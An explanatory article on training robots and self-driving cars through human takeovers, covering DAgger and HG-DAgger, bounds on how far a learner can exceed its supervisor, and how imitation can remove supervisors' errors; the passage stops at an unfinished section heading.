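# Can an agent trained by human takeover become better than its supervisor?

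## What is takeover-based training, and what would count as beating the supervisor?

In takeover-based training, a machine learns a task while a person, or sometimes another program, watches it work. The machine is the learner and the watcher is the supervisor. The learner acts on its own until the supervisor sees it going wrong and takes control. The supervisor acts for a while and then hands control back, and the recorded episode becomes training data. Many papers call the takeover an intervention. The supervisor's actions while in control are called the correction. Engineers use the method mainly for self-driving cars and robot arms.

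A learner trained by someone who steps in to fix its mistakes may be limited to doing what that person would have done. Whether it can do better depends on which part of a takeover it learns from and on what "better than the supervisor" means.

### A car and a robot arm

The most familiar supervisor is the safety driver. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, its 2026 rules for testing autonomous cars, requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the road and the driving system, and be able to take over at any time.

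In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues turned a similar arrangement into a training method. A real car had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road. Because the obstacles were simulated, two people shared the supervision. A safety driver guarded against accidents, while a second driver, who could see the obstacles, taught the learner with an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals. Turning the wheel took control from the learner, and pressing a button gave it back. The learner started from 10,000 recorded human actions and went through five further rounds of driving, most of which added 2,000 more. The last round added fewer because by then the learner rarely got into trouble.

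In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had an operator teleoperate, or remotely control, a robot arm using a SpaceMouse, a knob on a fixed base that the operator pushes and twists to move the arm. One task was to press a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The operator first teleoperated the arm to collect examples of success and failure, which the researchers used to train a program that recognises from camera images whether the job is done. The operator then gave 20 to 30 complete demonstrations. After that, the arm practised by itself, and the operator stepped in when it got stuck or headed for a state it could not recover from. The operator stepped in often at the start and less as the arm improved.

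*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) gives an example of a simple takeover. A robot is fitting a gear when the gear jams. The operator moves a SpaceMouse until the robot is back in an acceptable position, then stops moving the mouse, which returns control to the robot.

In all these cases a person decides when to take over. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that check robot behaviour, contrasts this with systems in which a program decides, for example by calling for human help when a situation looks unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. The timing of a takeover then reflects the program's assessment rather than the person's.

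### Policies, returns and two ways of learning

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. The learner has a policy, and so does the supervisor when in control, even if nobody could write it down.

To say how good a policy is, one needs a reward: a number attached to what happens at each step. The return is the total reward over an episode, and J(π) is the average return when π is in control. Researchers often multiply each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step that passes before it arrives:

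J(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

An earlier success then adds more to the return. Luo and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when their recogniser detected a finished task and 0 otherwise, so raising the return meant raising the chance of success.

A value function estimates future return. V(s) is the expected return from situation s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and then following that policy. For the jammed gear, if success counts as 1 and we ignore γ, Q might be 0.2 for pushing harder and 0.9 for backing off and trying again.

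Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce someone else's actions. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a policy to a person's recorded actions. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, has the supervisor say which action to take in the situations the learner itself reaches. Both methods score a policy by how closely it matches the supervisor, so a policy that copies a clumsy supervisor exactly gets a perfect score. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and observes the rewards, and training shifts it toward actions that lead to a higher return, whether or not the supervisor would have chosen them.

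### What a takeover session records

A session produces data on the supervisor's corrections, the moments when the supervisor took over, and the stretches when the supervisor let the learner continue. Training methods differ a good deal in which of these they use.

The correction is the easiest part to use, because it pairs situations with actions the learner can copy. It also covers situations that an ordinary demonstration would seldom reach, such as a car already skidding. Kelly and colleagues kept only this part of their takeover sessions. But corrections teach recovery, and Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, point out that a learner could copy every recovery perfectly and still have no incentive to stay out of trouble in the first place. They trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a right turn. The version that learned from corrections alone stopped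 hitting the walls, but it wove about, and its steering was nearly twice as jerky as the human driver's. Its data consisted largely of sharp swerves. Corrections also differ in purpose. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes between pulling the arm away from danger and showing it how to finish the job, and a record that mixes the two will confuse the learner.

A takeover indicates that the supervisor disapproved of what the learner had just done. Spencer and colleagues marked the learner's last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. A learner can train on this signal alone. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), for example, rewarded a car for the distance it covered before its safety driver took control. The simplest signal is an emergency stop, where the supervisor halts the robot without showing it what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*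 (2026) uses this as its test case.

Takeovers can be hard to interpret. Until 2026, California required companies to report every time a test car left autonomous mode. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, because they covered precautionary and routine takeovers as well as real failures. Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a malfunction in the system's driving. A learner has the same problem if it treats every takeover as proof of a mistake.

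Periods when the supervisor doesn't intervene are also data, though less obviously. Spencer and colleagues treat them as tacit approval, meaning that whatever the learner did was good enough, even where the supervisor would have acted differently. This matters for whether the learner can surpass the supervisor, because the data now include approved behaviour that differs from the supervisor's own. If a driver lets the car take a bend along a line the driver would never have chosen, the learner may keep that line. But this approval doesn't rank one tolerated line against another, and the driver may simply not have been paying attention. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* makes the related point that avoiding takeovers narrows down the acceptable policies without singling out the best one. A learner that never provokes a takeover may therefore still be worse than its supervisor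 at the task.

Some systems add a task reward, a signal of success that does not depend on whether the supervisor took over. The recogniser that Luo and colleagues trained provides such a reward. The reward does not depend on how well the operator handles any given takeover, but it still depends on people, because the recogniser learned from roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure that people had produced by teleoperation.

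### Acting skill and judging skill

Acting skill is how well a supervisor performs the task when in control, and judging skill is how well the supervisor can tell good behaviour from bad while watching. A passenger who has never learned to drive has a fair amount of judging skill but almost no acting skill. The passenger can see that the car is drifting toward a parked van and would be right to shout, but grabbing the wheel might be worse than letting the car drift.

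In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) formalize this split by describing a supervisor with two functions. One gives the probability of a takeover given the recent past, and the other gives the supervisor's actions once in control. They measured both in eight people, all familiar with teleoperation, who used a SpaceMouse to supervise a simulated arm on three tasks.

Every participant tended to take over at a sensible time, after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. Their corrections were much weaker. The researchers scored each action by estimating how many steps to the goal it implied and dividing by the number for the best available action, so 1 is optimal and higher scores are worse. Ordinary human demonstrations averaged 1.91, while corrections averaged 3.16. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in.

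The "best available action" here comes from a policy the researchers trained themselves. That policy scores 1 by construction, so the figures measure distance from it, not from perfection. A stalled robot is also easy to notice. Still, these supervisors seem to have been considerably better at noticing problems than at correcting them, probably in part because a correction starts from a bad position, at a moment the supervisor did not plan.

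A supervisor's judgment can fail too. Spencer and colleagues tried a simulated supervisor that gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, and the learners' progress levelled off early. So a learner that copies corrections seems limited by how well the supervisor acts, and one that uses the timing of takeovers, or their absence, by how well the supervisor judges.

### What "better" can mean

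A claim that the learner beats the supervisor needs a measure and an opponent, and the choice of either can reverse the answer.

The usual measures are success rate, speed and consistency, and an agent can beat its supervisor on one but not another. In the experiment with the small car, the version trained by behavioural cloning steered more smoothly than the human driver but never learned to take the turn without hitting something. Return under a stated reward combines several measures into one number, but that settles the ranking only for people who accept the reward.

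The supervisor to beat might be the average one, the best one, or one hampered by the equipment. Luo and colleagues describe performance that surpasses human teleoperation, which is a lower bar than surpassing a human. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026) had sixteen people, from novices to eye surgeons, steer an instrument inside a simulated eye, both by hand and through a device that commanded a robot holding the same instrument. Everyone reached all five targets both ways without injuring the eye, so the device did not lower their success rate. They took three times as long with the device, although they were still getting faster when the trials ended. *TouchBridge* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap for tasks such as screwing in a bulb, where people wearing sensor gloves recorded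 demonstrations seven times faster than people teleoperating a robot hand.

How a supervisor controls the robot also affects how hard the supervisor is to beat. In *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), demonstrations took 8% to 22% less time when an operator guided the robot arm by hand instead of through a SpaceMouse, but the trained policies ended up about equally fast and reliable. The comparison used only one operator, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

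The last baseline is the pair, a learner working with a supervisor ready to take over. J(learner) can exceed J(supervisor) and still fall short of J(pair), the pair's return.

The invented numbers below show how these choices interact. Each row covers 100 attempts to insert the same part. Reward A gives 100 points for a success and subtracts 1 point per second. Reward B does the same but also subtracts 200 points for each failure, perhaps because a failure ruins the part.

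| | Successes | Average time | Spread of times | Return, reward A | Return, reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 94 | 8 s | 1 s | 86 | 74 |
| Average supervisor, 3D mouse | 90 | 20 s | 6 s | 70 | 50 |
| Best supervisor, 3D mouse | 97 | 14 s | 3 s | 83 | 77 |
| Average supervisor, bare hands | 99 | 4 s | 2 s | 95 | 93 |
| Learner with average supervisor taking over by 3D mouse | 98 | 10 s | 4 s | 88 | 84 |

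The learner beats the average supervisor on every measure when the supervisor uses a 3D mouse. It is faster and steadier than the best supervisor and scores higher under reward A, but it fails twice as often and so scores lower under reward B. When the average supervisor uses bare hands instead of the mouse, the learner is better only on steadiness.

The pair does better than the learner alone under both rewards, even though the supervisor performs worse than the learner. In this example, takeovers prevent enough failures to make up for the time they use. Crediting the pair's 98 successes to the learner would be a mistake, which *Physical AI* guards against by counting any episode that contains a takeover as assisted, even if the learner finished it alone.

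## Does copying the supervisor's corrections cap the learner at the supervisor's skill?

A learner trained only to copy corrections can be expected to become about as good as its supervisor at best, because its training doesn't take success at the task into account. The mathematics of imitation largely supports this, but the best-known theorems do not prove it. They show that a copy need not be much worse than the original, which leaves open whether it can be better.

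### Why plain copying drifts

Behavioural cloning uses recordings of the supervisor acting alone. The clone makes small errors, and an error can lead to a situation that the supervisor never got into and so never demonstrated. The clone is then more likely to err again. Researchers call this compounding error.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program trained to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning algorithm that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle, had no example of what to do there, and stayed stuck. More demonstrations did not help, because the planner never got stuck, so its recordings contained no escapes.

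The cost of drifting can grow with the square of the episode's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the clone chooses a different action from the supervisor, measured in situations the supervisor visits. Then

J(supervisor) − J(clone) ≤ T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because the clone has T chances to make a mistake, and another because a mistake may spoil every remaining step. Suppose the clone errs 1% of the time and any error ruins the rest of the episode. On average, it loses about 0.5 points over 10 steps and about 2 over 20, roughly four times as much for twice the length. Over 100 steps it loses about 37. The bound for 100 steps is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 points, which is the entire reward, so it doesn't rule out losing everything.

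Later work has found the quadratic figure too pessimistic in some settings and too optimistic in others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the supervisor's action. If the supervisor always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner's model can represent the supervisor's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, the shortfall is guaranteed to grow no faster than in proportion to T. They prove that under those conditions no method of querying the supervisor interactively does better in every case. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes barely affected the clone's shortfall when they scaled the rewards to keep the total constant. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow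 with length.

Robots are a harder case, because steering angles and joint movements vary continuously and a clone never matches them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with episode length, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. It helps to commit to several actions at a time, to use a more flexible kind of policy, or to start from demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone avoids the problem in general. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore proposes changes to how the policy executes its actions and how people gather the data, because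 changing only the training procedure would not be enough.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to deal with drift. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The supervisor performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task. For every situation it reaches, the supervisor supplies the action that the supervisor would have taken there.
3. The new pairs of situations and actions join all the earlier data.
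4. The learner retrains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.
5. After the last round, the researchers keep whichever version did best in validation.

In early rounds, a weighted coin toss can also decide at each step whether to execute the supervisor's action or the learner's. This kept Mario from spending most of those rounds stuck in one place and slightly increased the distance travelled.

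Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, where a human demonstrated the steering. A learner that only cloned the human's driving kept falling off no matter how many laps it trained on, because the laps were all much alike. The DAgger learner never fell after 15 rounds of training, each about one lap long.

For a learner trained this way, they prove a bound that is linear in the length of the episode:

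J(supervisor) − J(learner) ≤ uTε

T is again the number of steps, and ε is now the rate of disagreement in the situations the learner itself reaches. The new symbol, u, is the most that one disagreement can worsen the result if the supervisor takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the episode. It is small for a car that has drifted within its lane and large for a car at the edge of a cliff.

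With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the learner disagrees with the supervisor once per episode on average. If the supervisor could always recover from a mistake while losing only one point, then u = 1 and the learner falls short of the supervisor by at most 1 point out of 100. If each recovery loses five points, the limit is 5. If a single mistake can ruin the episode, u is close to 100 and the bound is no better than the one for plain cloning.

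The 1% is an assumption about how well the learner can fit its data. DAgger's full theorem guarantees that, after a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT, one of the policies trained along the way meets the bound to within a small constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the data collected. That rate may be higher than a plain clone's, because the data now include awkward situations that are hard to recover from.

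### From labels to takeovers

DAgger is demanding for a human supervisor, who has to name the right action without being in control. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with an Xbox controller, then added 40 more episodes in each of two ways. In human-led collection they gave more demonstrations, while in robot-led collection they watched half-speed videos of the robot's attempts and marked with a mouse what it should have done. Policies trained on human-led data succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained on robot-led data.

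To find out why, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to label recordings of their own demonstrations with the mouse. The labels did not closely match how the students had acted, with a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm.

The study also included simulations on random grids with a program as the supervisor, which removed the difficulties of human supervision. Robot-led collection worked better when the learner used a simple linear model, but the two methods performed equally well when the model was rich enough to represent the supervisor's policy. This agrees with the later theory of Foster and colleagues. However, the study is limited as evidence about takeovers because its robot-led condition never let the student supervisors take control.

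HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues used on their car, lets the human take over and adds only the corrections to its data. The human has uninterrupted control while correcting and can feel the effect of each action. Neither is true in DAgger, where a coin toss decides whether the human or the learner is in control. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes how constant switching makes a system oscillate, so that people struggle to give useful corrections. In simulated driving, DAgger became less stable in later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the controls had begun to feel delayed to the human.

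In a short test on the real car, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and plain cloning had one collision and six departures. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's. This counted in its favour, which is reasonable if the goal is to drive like a person, but the same measure would penalise a learner that steered better than its teacher. HG-DAgger is still used to correct drift, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses it to test whether compounding error explains why robots benefit from executing long sequences of actions.

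### The cap, stated exactly

The DAgger bound can be rearranged as J(learner) ≥ J(supervisor) − uTε. This is a lower bound, so it allows the learner's return to be far above the supervisor's. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a version in which the learner's shortfall from the best possible return is at most the supervisor's shortfall plus a term for copying error. The paper shows that this bound is tight, meaning that the learner does that badly in at least one problem, but this doesn't rule out a better result in others.

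To find a ceiling, one needs a result known as the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for discounted returns. It uses the advantage of an action under the supervisor's value function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This is how much is gained or lost by taking action a once in situation s and then letting the supervisor finish, compared with letting the supervisor act throughout. For an episode of T steps without discounting, the lemma is

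J(learner) − J(supervisor) = average of [A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + … + A(s_T, a_T)]

where the average is over episodes in which the learner acts.

The proof starts with an episode that the supervisor controls throughout. The learner then takes the first step and the supervisor the rest, then the learner takes the first two steps, and so on until the learner controls everything. Each change hands the learner one more action and alters the average return by that action's average advantage. These changes add up to the difference in average return between the learner and the supervisor. Ross and colleagues prove their own bound this way, assuming that every disagreement lowers the return by the maximum, u.

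A perfect copy of the supervisor has an average advantage of zero at every step, so it earns exactly the supervisor's return.

The lemma also limits an imperfect copy from above. Let g be the most that a single disagreement can gain if the supervisor then finishes the episode. For a supervisor who always acts the same way in the same situation, agreement contributes nothing to the sum, and so

J(supervisor) − uTε ≤ J(learner) ≤ J(supervisor) + gTε

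This is the exact form of the cap. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and both u and g equal to 1, the learner's return is at most one point above or below the supervisor's. (Foster and colleagues use a single number, signed recoverability, for the larger of the two effects.) Training reduces ε, so a learner that copies more accurately can outperform the supervisor by less.

The training loss does not help the learner surpass the supervisor, because it penalizes good and bad deviations alike. In the earlier example of the jammed gear, pushing harder succeeded 20% of the time and backing off 90% of the time. If the supervisor always pushes harder, backing off has an advantage of +0.7, while an action that breaks the gear has an advantage of −0.2. A loss that counts disagreements treats each as one error. A loss based on distance has the same problem, since it penalizes steering five degrees to the left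 of the supervisor's angle as much as five degrees to the right, even if only one of them leads into a wall. A copying learner may find a better action by accident, but further training on the supervisor's choice will tend to remove it. The main exception is that copying can average out mistakes the supervisor makes inconsistently.

### Where the cap is loose

The bound keeps the learner close to the supervisor's skill only when ε is small, and ε counts their disagreements in every situation the learner reaches. DAgger collects a label in all of these situations, but HG-DAgger collects labels only during takeovers, so its new data doesn't push the learner toward the supervisor's behaviour where the supervisor chooses not to intervene. *RLIF* (Luo et al.) states that HG-DAgger keeps DAgger's bound. The bound does still hold, but the training no longer reduces disagreement in every situation,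 and when ε is large the bound allows the learner to be much better or much worse than the supervisor.

Suppose that in 90 of 100 steps the learner's usual action is worth 0.2 points more than the supervisor's, and the supervisor never takes over in those steps. In the other 10, the learner copies the corrections perfectly. By the lemma, it finishes 18 points above the supervisor, even though all its labels came from the supervisor.

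The learner needs a source for those better habits. In the experiment by Kelly and colleagues, the learner began as a clone of the human driver, so most of what it kept was the driver's own style. A learner that starts with skill from other training, such as practice in a simulator or demonstrations by better operators, has more to keep. But it may lose some of that skill, because retraining a neural network on corrections also changes its behavior in similar situations that nobody corrected.

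Experiments in *RLIF* show both effects. Luo and colleagues trained simulated supervisors of different strengths for three tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping. In the scores below, 100 is the level of a reference expert, and each arrow leads from the supervisor's approximate score to the HG-DAgger learner's.

| Task | Strong supervisor | Middling supervisor | Weak supervisor | Plain cloning |
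|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 → 73 | 40 → 60 | 10 → 29 | 54 |
| Walking | 110 → 54 | 70 → 45 | 20 → 12 | 44 |
| Hopping | 110 → 80 | 40 → 41 | 15 → 25 | 65 |

The learner clearly beat its supervisor in three of the nine cases. In all three, the supervisor was worse than the plain clone, whose score doesn't depend on the supervisor's level and so probably reflects the starting data. Most likely, the learner beat the supervisor because it kept some of the skill it started with. The weak supervisors still harmed their learners, which finished well below the plain clone on every task and, in walking, below the supervisor too.

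These supervisors took over whenever the learner's action differed enough from their own, so they blocked large improvements along with large mistakes. A person who steps in only when something looks wrong would block fewer improvements. How many the learner keeps would then depend on how well the supervisor judges its actions.

### Why the learner often ends up worse

Most of the learners in the table finished below their supervisors, which is common. One cause is a shortage of corrections. In the theory, DAgger's guaranteed maximum shortfall halves each time the number of episodes doubles. Takeovers also become rarer as the learner improves, and the remaining problems seldom come up. Each correction can still be an efficient use of the supervisor's effort. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measures that effort by the number of situations labelled, rather than by whole episodes,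 and proves that interactive labelling then beats plain cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

Late reactions are another cause. *RLIF* gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision, but who would have slowed down much earlier if driving alone. A learner that copies the correction learns only to brake hard at the last moment. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and respond to it quickly.

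The supervisor may also see things that the learner can't. The driver in Kelly and colleagues' experiment could see the whole road, while the learner received seven numbers, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle in each lane. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the learner's sensors miss, the learner gets recordings of braking and of not braking in situations it can't tell apart, and no amount of data will help it choose between them. The Mario experiment had the same problem. The planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, whereas the learner saw only features of the image. With DAgger, the learner covered about 3,030 units of stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300, on a difficulty level that an average human player finds fairly easy. Part of that gap may be due to the learner's simple linear model.

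Finally, DAgger can settle on a poor policy because it compares policies on the situations it has collected. Laskey and colleagues describe a racing car that comes to a fork between a paved road and a muddy track. A poor first policy takes the track. The supervisor marks that one turn as wrong, then supplies hundreds of labels for driving well on mud. The learner can agree with nearly all of these labels and still take the wrong road every time. Laskey and colleagues also prove that a similar failure can happen even with unlimited data, but their proof uses a learner that must choose the same direction at every fork. A more flexible learner could learn the right turn, so the result applies mainly to learners that can't represent what the supervisor does.

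## Can a copy be better than the people it copies?

A learner can become better than the people it copies if it leaves out some of their mistakes. It doesn't need to be able to recognise mistakes to do this. If it favours what its supervisors usually do over what they occasionally do, it will leave out their occasional errors.

### Eleven supervisors and a vote

Suppose eleven supervisors each choose between two actions, one right and one wrong. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the group does what the majority prefers. The group is then right whenever at least six of its members are. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

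C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of eleven. Adding this up for k = 6 to 11 gives 0.221 + 0.236 + 0.177 + 0.089 + 0.027 + 0.004, or about 75%. With 101 such supervisors the figure would be about 98%.

Now suppose all eleven learned from the same faulty manual and are wrong in the same 40% of situations. Every vote is unanimous, and the group is right 60% of the time, no matter how many more people who learned from that manual join it.

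Real groups usually fall in between. Say each supervisor is right 67.5% of the time in four-fifths of situations, but only 30% of the time in the remaining fifth, where the wrong action looks tempting. The average is still 60%. A majority vote of eleven supervisors is right about 73% of the time. A larger group approaches 80% but never passes it, because in the tempting situations extra voters only make the wrong answer more certain. *Odds Law* (2026) treats such shared causes of error in general. If the correlation between voters' errors is 0.1, a thousand voters do no better than about ten independent ones. Voting still converges on the right answer if the shared causes never push the voters' chance of being right below 50%.

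Adding a weaker supervisor can help if they make different mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a program that learned how much weight to give each of fifteen language models when combining their predictions. It gave more weight to models whose errors were unusual, and a model's own accuracy had almost no effect on its weight. But disagreement alone doesn't make a group more accurate. The paper also cites forecasting data in which groups with more spread-out estimates were further from the truth.

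### How a learner takes a vote

Nobody polls the supervisors when the learner acts. The vote happens through the training data. If k supervisors contribute equally, a learner that fits their pooled records perfectly ends up with the average of their policies:

π(a | s) = [π₁(a | s) + π₂(a | s) + … + πₖ(a | s)] / k

A learner that picks its actions with these probabilities is right 60% of the time in the first example, no more often than its supervisors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that such a learner can never beat the best of the people it copies, because its average reward is the average of theirs.

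The improvement comes from a setting called temperature (τ), which controls how strongly the learner favours its most likely action. In the usual form, each probability p becomes p^(1/τ), and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. A 60–40 split becomes about 69–31 at τ = 0.5 and 98–2 at τ = 0.1. When τ is close to zero, the learner almost always takes its most likely action, which amounts to a majority vote.

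Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained three networks on games from the website Lichess, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They received no reward for good moves and were never shown the board. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish its rating.

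At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At high temperatures, they did not surpass the players they were trained on. The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, never exceeded that rating. For the first network, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

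Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its data were less varied. They measured how much players' moves differed in the same position and found less variation at each higher cap. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that random slips don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. That seems plausible, though it rests on three networks, and they could measure variation only in positions that came up often, mainly openings and endgames. They call what the networks achieved "just denoising of errors" and say it offers no evidence that a copy can find solutions beyond a human expert.

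### One supervisor's slips and habits

The majority vote can also come from one supervisor who meets the same situation many times. In the earlier example of the jammed gear, backing off worked 90% of the time and pushing harder 20%. An operator who backs off in 70% of jams and pushes harder in the rest succeeds 69% of the time, while a learner that always takes the operator's more common action succeeds 90% of the time. But if the operator pushes harder in 70% of jams, the operator succeeds 41% of the time and the learner only 20%, because the learner pushes harder every time.

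Long before the chess experiments, psychologists found that a copy could outperform the person it copied. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was more likely to be psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to that person's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did.

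The average correlation with the true diagnosis rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. By Goldberg's equations, removing the psychologists' inconsistency raised it by about 0.07, but the formulas were too simple to capture some of the psychologists' real skill, which lowered it by a little under 0.05. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did better, at 0.35. Fitting a formula to that average brought no further gain, presumably because the averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. Goldberg also quotes a 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception, the formula will reproduce it.

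Later studies mostly support this. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered 52 judgment tasks, and formulas beat the people they copied in 42 of them. The average gain in correlation was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The expert gain is uncertain enough that it could be zero, and Kaufmann and Wittmann don't consider the difference between novices and experts firmly established.

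The same effect appears in machine control as well as in diagnosis. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, calls it the clean-up effect and reports that clones of human operators had occasionally surpassed the originals at balancing a pole, piloting aircraft and operating cranes. But the same methods did not guarantee a working clone. In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019), behavioural cloning performed much worse when the researchers added random errors to a simulated expert's actions, though averaging should remove errors of that kind. A likely reason is that averaging needs many examples of similar situations, and the proofs in *Transcendence* assume unlimited data.

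Takeovers rarely provide several examples of the same situation, since each begins from a slightly different kind of trouble. With enough takeovers, a supervisor's twitches on the controls will average out, but habits will not. If a safety driver brakes late in nearly every takeover, most of the examples will show late braking. A blind spot may not show up in the corrections at all, because a driver who never notices cyclists on the left never takes over to avoid them.

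Averaging can even do harm when the actions are steering angles or joint movements. If half the corrections steer left around a parked van and half steer right, a learner that averages the angles drives into the van. The review *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) notes that drivers with different strategies produce such conflicts, so the learner needs a way to combine or filter their demonstrations.

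A copy doesn't always pick up a habit, however. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this with language models, using a form of training similar to DAgger, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to them. One teacher cut a list short in 48% of its answers and another in 78%. When training penalised the student for writing things the teacher considered unlikely, the student never made the error in 800 samples per run, probably because a student that never makes an error gets no encouragement to continue it. When training instead penalised the student for missing things the teacher might write, it picked up the error from the 48% teacher at slightly more than half the teacher's rate. Training lasted only 42 steps, so the student might eventually have picked up the error under the first penalty too.

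A student can also do better than its teacher by gaining good habits faster than it loses its own. In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), two student models learned simulated household chores in the same general way. At their peak, they solved 57.4% of the tasks their teachers usually failed and over 93% of those their teachers usually solved. In one task, heating an apple, the student quickly learned from its teacher to go to the microwave. It already knew to heat the apple once there, which the teacher rarely did, and it had only partly lost that knowledge in training. This case is closer to the HG-DAgger learners that kept some of their starting skill than to a majority vote.

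### Choosing between supervisors and combining them

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a copy can do better than everyone it copies. In skill denoising, the copy removes people's errors. In skill selection, it follows whoever is good at each case. In skill generalization, it combines what different people know to handle a case that none of them could.

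They tested all three by training a language model on paragraphs in which simulated experts made true and false claims about a fictional world. In the denoising test, each expert got as few as 20% of the facts right, yet a model trained on the paragraphs of 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. Because the false answers were scattered, the true answer could be more common than any single false one without being in the majority.

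Selection can work even where most people are wrong, provided that people contribute more data on the things they do well. For two supervisors, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the copy can beat both only if

average of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] > 0

where r is how well each supervisor does in a situation, g is the share of the data on it that comes from that supervisor, and the average is over situations. Suppose one operator gets 90% of grasps right and 50% of insertions, and the other the reverse. If the two tasks are equally common, each operator averages 70%. If both contribute equally to both tasks, a faithful copy also averages 70%. If 80% of the data on each task comes from the operator who is good at it, the copy averages 82%, with no change of temperature. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that everyone contributes equally in every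 situation. A company with several operators could arrange it by sending each kind of takeover to whoever handles it best.

In the experiments, selection worked almost perfectly with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) found a similar benefit in chess. Its model switches between parts trained on individual grandmasters, and it played better than an otherwise identical model whose parts were trained on randomly shuffled games. But the paper tested the individual parts against Stockfish at its lowest level, so the result doesn't show that a copy can outplay grandmasters.

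Combining skills was harder. One expert might know where a person was born and another might know who governs that town, and the model had to combine the two facts to name the governor. It answered correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and over 60% of the time when it wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues point out that their taxonomy doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the sources had.

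### Keeping only the good corrections

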